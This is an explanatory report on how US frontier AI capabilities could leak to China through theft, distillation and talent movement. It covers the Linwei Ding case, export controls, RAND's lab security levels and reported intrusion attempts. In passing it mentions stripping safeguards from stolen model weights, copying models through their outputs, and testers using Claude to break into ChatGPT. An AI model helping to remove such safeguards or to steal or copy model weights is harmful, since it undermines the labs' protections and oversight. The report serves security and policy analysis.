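# Leakage of US Frontier AI Capabilities to China Through Espionage, Distillation and Talent Flows

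## What can leak from a US AI lab, and why does it matter?

US companies train most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. Lohn leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University.

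US officials and companies attribute part of this closeness to leaks from American labs. They point to files that insiders or hackers took, Chinese models trained on the answers of American ones, and researchers who took their knowledge to a new employer. How much each helps a Chinese developer depends on which part of the work it replaces.

### How developers build a frontier model

The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call these strengths the model's weights. A training algorithm adjusts them a little after each mistake, and by the end of training they hold what the model has learned. The weights are stored as numbers in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

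The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes the stages of this work. Developers collect text, images and other material from across the internet, then remove duplicates and harmful content. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples. A language model, for instance, practices predicting how a text continues. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips linked in large clusters. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

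Post-training makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is right. Since the start of 2025, according to the same survey, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from increasing model size. The clearest case is reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. US providers mostly hide this text, called the reasoning trace, from customers.

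A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API), as the leading US labs do with their best models. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer that can skip even one stage saves a lot of money.

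### What a taker could do with each part

The weights are the most complete thing a thief could take. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, they combine the results of everything expensive that went into the model: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. Training alone reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. To use the weights, a thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure of the network before training. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is a small amount of information, which a thief might work out from the weights file itself. The thief could then run the model without the developer monitoring it and,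 as Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Banerjee is more doubtful about the commercial value of a stolen model. A thief who sold access to it would compete with a developer that has more chips and lower costs, and open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier reduce what a buyer would pay. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model. Lohn gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, which was available only to selected users in April 2026. He said China would have to steal Mythos if it wanted to know what the model could do.

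Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models with the same computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses a slightly wider definition that includes more efficient ways to run a finished model. Its examples include network architectures, rules for dividing computing power between model size and data, ways of filtering training text, and post-training methods. It cites an estimate that the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. A developer a year behind in methods would therefore need about three times the computing power for the same result, and could in principle avoid that by learning what the leader knows. However, researchers published much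 of the progress behind this estimate, and only the part that a lab has kept secret can leak.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training method helps only an actor with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though an actor without them could sell it to one that has them. Secrets also vary in how hard they are to move. A complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while some of the most valuable ideas can be shared in a phone call or a conversation at a party. Secrets also lose value over time, some faster than others. A trick that another lab will find within weeks is hardly worth stealing, but others may stay valuable for years.

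Designs for chips and for the clusters that link them, the machinery on which all training depends, are a separate kind of secret. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took such documents, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that these documents could substantially accelerate Chinese AI development. Mahmood works at the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that backs President Trump's AI agenda, and he argued in his testimony for a stronger US response.

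Lohn is more cautious about how much a blueprint helps. He gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. They are difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes experience that teams of engineers have gathered over decades. A chip design is similarly limited because whoever takes it still needs a factory that can make the chip. Software for running a cluster is easier to reuse, but whoever takes it must adapt it to the chips they have.

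US labs sell access to their models, so model outputs leave the lab constantly. A competitor can send a US model a large number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. The competitor doesn't get the weights or the training recipe, and it needs its own base model, chips for the further training, and enough accounts to gather the answers. Distillation is also a common technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that distillation by competitors is hard to defend against without making the product less useful.

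The know-how in people's heads overlaps with algorithmic secrets but also includes judgment about which experiments are worth running on a cluster, the ability to spot a training run that is going wrong, and knowledge of what a lab tried without success. Mahmood notes that experiments, not the final training of released models, use most of the computing power at many frontier developers. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer some of that computing power, though the employer still needs chips and a capable team.

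Know-how has been the hardest of these things to copy remotely, but Lohn expects that to change as companies write down their procedures and institutional knowledge for AI agents to use. This puts more know-how into files that hackers can copy.

### One finished model, or the means to build the next

Mahmood considers weights the more acute vulnerability in some respects, because whoever holds them can use them at once, while trade secrets take further work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue nearly the opposite for certain secrets. A weight file provides one model as it was when stolen, but a better training method improves every model its holder trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Someone who learned of it before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could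 have made every later model much more useful.

The two rankings fit different recipients, and China has both kinds. An army or intelligence service that wants a capable hacking tool right away would prefer the weights. A company that already trains models near the frontier has the chips and engineers to use leaked methods, so it would gain more over time from know-how.

The distinction between weights and know-how is not perfectly sharp, because weights reveal some of the methods used to make them, especially the architecture. Banerjee adds two cases in which they would reveal more. If a lab had trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could question the model about them. And if an unreleased model could do a large share of AI research, a thief could use it to help develop the next one. As models get better at research, stolen weights would provide more of the know-how as well.

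### Three channels, and the chip controls around them

Through espionage, insiders or hackers can steal anything stored as a file, including model weights. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer only what those answers reveal, but it doesn't require a break-in. Talent flows spread know-how as researchers move between labs and countries, and most of these moves are ordinary job changes or students going home.

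All three happen while the US controls exports of advanced chips to limit the computing power that Chinese developers can use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these controls on October 7, 2022, for advanced computing chips and the equipment that makes them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as restricting exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". Since November 2023, US exporters have also needed a license to send such chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this requirement as still fully in force in 2026.

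In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what goes to US customers and require an outside laboratory to examine every shipment before export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any of the chips on offer. According to Lohn, this is because Beijing wants to build up its own chip industry even if that means shortages, though he also notes that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips.

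A rule in force since November 19, 2026 tightened the controls again. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese users from getting around the limits by renting American chips in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered companies there.

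Leaks weaken chip controls. A method that halves the computing power a model needs helps a developer short of chips as much as doubling its supply would, and a distilled dataset may spare it experiments it lacks the chips to run. But a shortage of chips also limits the value of a leak, because the developer still needs chips to train with a stolen method or to serve a stolen model to many users.

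### The lead that some plans assume

Some plans for the arrival of very powerful AI depend on the United States being ahead, alone or with allies. In the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain and hold a lead in AI, then bargain with China from strength. A related argument for tighter lab security is that a lead would give the leader time to make its systems safe. Both require a secured lead, meaning a capability gap that the leader can stop others from closing by theft or copying for long enough to use it. Whether the United States could ever have had one depends on how large the gap is, how much of China's progress came through leaks that better security would have stopped, and how fast Chinese developers would have advanced without those leaks.

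### Crime, breach of contract and lawful movement

The word "leak" covers acts that the law treats differently. Taking valuable business secrets for someone else's economic benefit is theft of trade secrets, a federal crime (18 U.S.C. 1832). Doing so while intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit is economic espionage, a more serious crime (18 U.S.C. 1831). An employee who copies confidential files for a Chinese state program can face both charges.

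Unauthorized distillation breaks the terms that a customer accepts when opening an account, and may involve false identities. It is much less clear whether the copying itself is a crime. Lohn told the commission it was uncertain whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking), the Digital Millennium Copyright Act or the economic espionage statute prohibits it. Senators had introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act that April, but he doubted it was strong enough to deter such theft. Political language about distillation is stronger than the law clearly supports. Mahmood refers to "stolen outputs" and illegal distillation, but the wrong he describes is mostly a violation of the labs' terms of service.

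A great deal of know-how also spreads without any wrongdoing. Chinese developers, like everyone else, learned about the transformer, the architecture under nearly all current language models, from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. Anyone may read such papers, download open-weight models, or try to work out how a rival's product does something new. Engineers may change employers and take their skills along, but not their old employer's files or specific secrets. Brundage observes that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them, and in those cases it can be hard even for the person moving to tell experience from theft.

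## What did Linwei Ding take from Google, and what did the courts decide?

While he worked at Google, Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand internal files and set up a company in China. His case went to a full trial, so the public record on it is better than on most alleged thefts of American AI technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the trial judge acquitted him of espionage but left the theft convictions in place, and by October both sides were appealing. Pages written between January and August often still describe him as convicted of economic espionage.

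### A year of uploads

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that ran Google's supercomputing data centers, focusing on the efficiency of their graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about those data centers. His employment agreement barred him from using the documents for anyone else's benefit, keeping copies when he left or taking on competing work. Google limited such documents to employees whose jobs involved them, logged file transfers and used a data loss prevention system to monitor what left its network.

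Ding got past these controls by copying material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work MacBook, converting the notes to PDF files, and uploading the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this at intervals from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. Prosecutors said the method helped him avoid immediate detection.

The government's figures for what Ding took differ. The indictment alleged more than 1,000 files. By the summer of 2026, prosecutors were counting 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, gives "more than two thousand pages", and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese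 Firm* reports that prosecutors singled out 105 documents. The smaller figures probably cover only the material prosecutors called trade secrets, and the larger ones everything confidential he uploaded.

### Two Chinese start-ups

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The offer was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time) plus a bonus and stock. Rongshu planned to develop software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and from December he joined meetings with investors to raise money for Rongshu. On April 17, 2023, Rongshu's chief executive told potential investors that Ding was the company's chief technology officer, a role Ding never told Google about.

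By May 30, 2023, four weeks after that series of uploads ended, Ding had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and was acting as its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to the thousands of chips in an AI data center, which was close to Ding's work at Google. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, accepted Zhisuan, and in November Ding signed over a seven percent stake to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for investment. He pitched the company to investors in Beijing on November 24. A few days later he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

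The evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese state dates from late 2023. On November 17 he circulated a presentation that cited national policies encouraging a domestic AI industry. In December he prepared an application to a talent program in Shanghai. Such government programs offer salaries, research funds or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. He wrote in the application that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal Zhisuan memo of December 14 described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

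### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China, and this time Google noticed. He told a company investigator on December 8 that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. He also signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or either Chinese company. At Ding's request, a colleague had scanned his badge at the office door on December 4, 6 and 8 so that he seemed to be at work in the United States.

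Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024, and resigned on December 26, 2023. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning. By then he had already signed a statement that he no longer had them.

Around December 29, Google learned of the investor pitch in Beijing. It suspended Ding's network access, locked his laptop and searched his network history. Only then did it find the files he had uploaded in 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home and seized his devices on January 6, the day before his flight, and searched his personal accounts a week later.

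### What was in the files

The indictment divides the trade secrets into seven categories, all of them about the machinery for training and running AI models.

Three categories concern tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for its own AI work. They include internal specifications for the chip's four main parts: the core that does most of the calculation, a unit for data that is mostly zeros, the connection to memory, and the links between chips. They also include designs for the machines and larger systems that hold the chips, and for the software that divides work among them. Two categories cover the equivalent machines and software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company. The last two cover a SmartNIC, a network card that takes over communication tasks from a server's main processor, and its software.

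None of the categories in the indictment consists of model weights, training data or training methods. Google's Gemini models appear only as an example of what the chips are for. The charges do not describe each of the thousand or so files, and Ding had authorized access to some information about the AI models that ran on the data centers. Still, prosecutors did not charge him with taking weights or training methods, and they had strong reason to do so if they had found any.

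The documents were still valuable. Training a large model involves spreading work across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and poor coordination leaves many of them idle. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

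A Chinese start-up could have used some of the stolen material much more easily than the rest. Lohn's caution about stolen chip blueprints applies to the TPU designs. The GPU and scheduling documents better matched what Zhisuan planned to sell. A company with a limited supply of American GPUs could benefit from getting more work out of each one. The US introduced its controls on those chips in October 2022, while Ding was uploading files.

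### Two statutes for the same files

The U.S. Department of Justice's first *Indictment* (2024), dated March 5, 2024, charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets and no espionage. The superseding indictment of February 4, 2025 replaced these with fourteen counts, one of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of files.

Both crimes require that the defendant took, copied or kept a trade secret without permission. For theft of trade secrets, under section 1832, prosecutors must also prove that he meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, such as a rival company or his own start-up, and knew that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, under section 1831, they must prove that he intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its agents. Each count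 of theft carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, while each count of espionage carries up to fifteen years and $5 million.

Ding's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft. District Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June 2025. He wrote that section 1831 does not require a government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reported. A person who steals on his own initiative can therefore commit the crime if he means to help a foreign state.

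At a hearing in April 2025, the judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Critics had made a similar complaint about the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ended in 2022. In the June ruling, Law360 reported, the judge called it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China as opposed to himself.

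### The trial and the verdict of January 29, 2026

The trial opened in San Francisco on January 12, 2026. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, and that prosecutors and Google were treating violations of company rules as crimes. Lora Krsulich, one of his lawyers, told jurors that being a bad employee is not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The defense also said that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, and that, like many Silicon Valley founders, he was planning a company before quitting his job.

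Prosecutors relied on the uploads, the December download and Ding's pitches to investors, in which he claimed he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. For the espionage counts, they also cited his references to Chinese national policy and his talent program application. They argued that he intended to help two entities that the Chinese government controls, by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom machine learning chips. The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts on January 29.

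### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

In February, Ding asked Chhabria to acquit him despite the guilty verdict or, failing that, to order a new trial. A judge can grant such an acquittal if no rational jury could have found the crime proved beyond a reasonable doubt.

In June Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. On June 29 he denied Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported, but he left for later whether the government had proved intent to benefit China's government. He decided that question on August 20 and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found the evidence sufficient for the seven theft counts, which stand.

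Prosecutors had dated all fourteen counts between June 2022 and April 17, 2023, but the evidence that Ding had Chinese state bodies in mind began only in September 2023. At a hearing in June, Chhabria told prosecutors that he could hardly infer an intent in April from what Ding did in September or October, Courthouse News reported.

Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that Ding had planned from the start to make his own company succeed by working with the Chinese government, and that a reasonable jury could trace the plan back to May 2022. People rarely write down such intentions, so juries often have to infer them from later conduct. The argument is weakened by the indictment's evidence from 2022, which concerns Rongshu, a start-up that was offering Ding a job. His own company, Zhisuan, appears only in 2023.

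Molly Priedeman relied on the December 2023 download. By then, Ding was applying to the talent program and Zhisuan was planning to sell to government agencies. She called the uploads and the download "different means of committing the same crime", with the same secrets and the same goal. If the jury could treat the whole period as one theft, his intentions in December would count. Chhabria suggested that the theft was complete in April, and said the government had never told the jury that Ding committed theft in December. Grant Fondo, for the defense, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

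The espionage counts were vulnerable partly because of how prosecutors had presented the case, but Chhabria's August order also found the evidence itself weak. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The judge also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

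Selling computing infrastructure to state bodies arguably benefits the state, even if the seller only wants money. Section 1831 could therefore apply to Ding, because it covers knowing as well as intending that a theft will benefit a foreign government. This argument helps the prosecution only if he already had such customers in mind when he committed the theft, which again depends on the dates.

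### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports the same prison term and restitution but a fine of $25,000.

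The defense had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). It argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. Prosecutors relied on intended loss, the financial harm that Ding meant to cause. The defense responded that, as the judge himself had found earlier, Ding built nothing from the files and seemed unable to get his start-up going. For comparison, Anthony Levandowski, who stole Google secrets about self-driving cars, received eighteen months after pleading guilty to one count, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

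The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press story of October 20. Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* of October 19. The government's appeal will be hard to win because it must show that a reasonable jury could have found the intent that Chhabria found unproved.

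### Sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On October 19, 2026, while the appeals were pending, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Beijing firm that runs MiraclePlus, and on three investment partnerships linked to that firm. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on January 5, 2023. The department had first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

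The department declared that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets on or after the day the act became law. It did not need to convince a jury or show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, the point on which the criminal case had failed. It faulted the incubator MiraclePlus for providing seed money in exchange for a share of Zhisuan. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) adds that Ding had told MiraclePlus about his experience with Google's internal technology.

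The sanctions on the MiraclePlus partnerships block their property, ban transactions with them other than imports of goods, and prohibit Americans from investing significant amounts in them, according to *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that MiraclePlus invests in Chinese technology start-ups generally. The sanctions therefore probably hurt it more than they hurt Zhisuan.

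China's commerce ministry said the next day that the sanctions severely harmed Chinese businesses, and it promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said the country's AI achievements came from long investment in research and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

### Did any capability reach China?

No public evidence indicates that a Chinese AI developer gained anything from Ding's files. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone. They established that he put the files in his own cloud account and later on his own computer. Zhisuan never turned them into a product. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* overstates what the government proved when it describes the material as "still gone". Mahmood's warning that the documents could substantially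 accelerate Chinese AI development is about what a capable recipient might do with them, and prosecutors identified no such recipient at trial.

The evidence does not rule out that Ding secretly passed on Google's secrets. He spent almost five months in China during the period of the uploads and was there again in late 2023. The December upload indicates that he could access a personal Google account from there. He could have shown someone a file without leaving a trace for the FBI to find. He also had more than four years' knowledge of Google's systems in his head.

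The case is stronger evidence about security inside a leading AI company than about Chinese progress. Google discovered the uploads about nineteen months after the first one. Ding did not break into anything, and Google had access to the transfer records that exposed him the whole time, but it searched them only after he made a new upload from China and pitched a rival company at a public investor event. An insider who avoided those two mistakes might have left with the files undetected, and prosecutors mostly learn about insiders who make mistakes.

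## How well can US labs keep out spies and hackers?

Google took about nineteen months to notice Linwei Ding's theft, even though it was clumsy. A foreign intelligence service could recruit a more careful insider and support them with hackers, money and years of preparation. In a 2024 report on model weights, RAND set out what a lab would need to do to stop increasingly strong attackers. The report's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are now commonly used to measure lab security.

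### RAND's five levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier labs and officials from US national security agencies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. A lab is at a given security level if it can probably stop the matching class of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
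|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group, or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

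China's intelligence services belong in the last two rows. According to RAND, even the most advanced states rarely mount the largest kind of operation, so most Chinese operations against a lab would probably be the kind SL4 is meant to stop.

The 38 methods include attacking outdated software, bribing or extorting employees, getting a spy hired, and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but open to states, so a lab moving from SL3 to SL4 has to defend against kinds of attack it could previously ignore. Developing a way into a web browser might cost a state $500,000, but reusing it costs little.

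To reach SL3, a lab needs to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people who can access them. Staff and software should use the weights through interfaces that make copying difficult. The lab also needs a program to detect insiders who might steal the weights.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, which adds measures to those for weights. They regard its two lowest levels as basic hygiene. At the third, a lab formally classifies its documents by sensitivity, watches for insider threats, checks its suppliers, and divides its network into sections so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others. At the fourth and fifth, researchers may have to work in isolated, shielded facilities, because spies can reconstruct data from the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off.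 The lab would also vet its staff to government standards and restrict their travel and communication.

The highest levels of security interfere with how AI companies work. A lab sells access to its models over the internet, so it can't disconnect the servers that hold them. Its researchers constantly run experiments on the models and share results to improve them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and give employees less access. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that these measures could slow the development of new models.

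Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that labs might be unable to implement some of the strictest measures without government help, and that secure buildings and vetting programs take years to set up. They take no position on whether the protection is worthwhile, which depends on the secret and on who wants it.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Rosen was harsher than the two sources, telling the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

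Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is reasonable, since much of what separates one level from the next, such as who can read which files, is hard to see from outside. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. In November it had told the Financial Times that it treated protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance".

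Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is better evidence than the leaked ratings, because the company knows its systems and has little reason to understate their security. Faisal reports that Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who string together new zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about), as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could protect against these threats, and that it was investing heavily to do so. The company and its critics therefore agree that a capable state could probably get in, whatever the exact rating.

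US law does little to make labs improve their security. Lohn told the US-China commission in April 2026 that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier AI, contain only generic requirements for incident reporting and cyber defenses. He suggested that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA might order AI developers to adopt specific measures, as the Transportation Security Administration did for pipelines and railways. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

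Attackers are also getting stronger. On the day of the report on OpenAI and Anthropic, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. They allegedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and lets hackers move quickly from one organization to the next. Reuters could not verify this report either. If it is accurate, the hackers got past agencies whose job includes catching foreign spies, and an AI lab would be an easier target.

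Companies use many layers of defense and assume that no single layer has to hold. Lohn said in April that an AI system that keeps probing could find a way through all of them, though he considered that danger more hypothetical than real at the time. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that by September, testers in a bug-hunting program had used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT.

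### Attempts with a reported tie to China

Ding's theft is the only case here that has led to a conviction. The other incidents with a reported link to China are either attempts that the target or a security firm disclosed, or allegations by US officials.

OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that a Chinese cyber-espionage group had targeted its employees with deceptive, highly personalized emails. Mahmood cites this as proof that Chinese hackers are already going after American AI developers. The emails do show that, but they were an attempt to break in, and OpenAI did not report a theft.

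Hackers also steal email logins by posing as real American AI experts. On October 1, 2026, the security firm Proofpoint described a suspected Chinese group, which it calls TA419, that did this (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). In February, the group wrote to an analyst at a US think tank in the name of a senior Anthropic employee, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July, it used the names of two former officials, one from the White House and one from the State Department, to invite experts to join a fake AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malicious files or tried to trick people into giving up their passwords.

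Proofpoint linked TA419 to China by its malware, its servers and its choice of targets. Such evidence is commonly used to attribute hacking but is weaker than a confession or an indictment, and China routinely denies such accusations. The group targeted fewer than ten people, who worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. Proofpoint concluded that the group was interested in how the US makes policy, not in stealing technology. The campaign used Anthropic's name but is not evidence of an attack on Anthropic.

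The most prominent allegation concerns the chip designer Nvidia. Its co-founder Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a data-center company. US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her and that she was passing information to Beijing, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). China denied any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but does not think the affair compromised company secrets or national security. So far there is no public evidence that AI technology reached China through the affair.

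Chinese hackers have stolen from large American technology companies before. Lohn cites Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from several of them in 2009. Google was among the victims, and the intruders could reportedly alter its source code.

### Attempts with no known tie to China

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum at OpenAI and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that hold its models. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government. The break-in became public when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

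Prosecutors have brought charges in two more recent cases. In one, an OpenAI engineer was arrested in October 2026 over a listening device in a conference room, and the engineer's alleged contact was a member of the Saudi royal family. In the other, US prosecutors charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) lists both among the cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to spying.

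Anthropic said in the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure its employees. These risks match two of RAND's 38 methods, placing a candidate and extortion, but the filing does not link the applicants to any particular country.

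Labs have also lost valuable files without any spying. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked around the end of March 2026. Lohn assumes that people in China combed through the code, as anyone could.

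### Has China stolen the weights of a frontier model?

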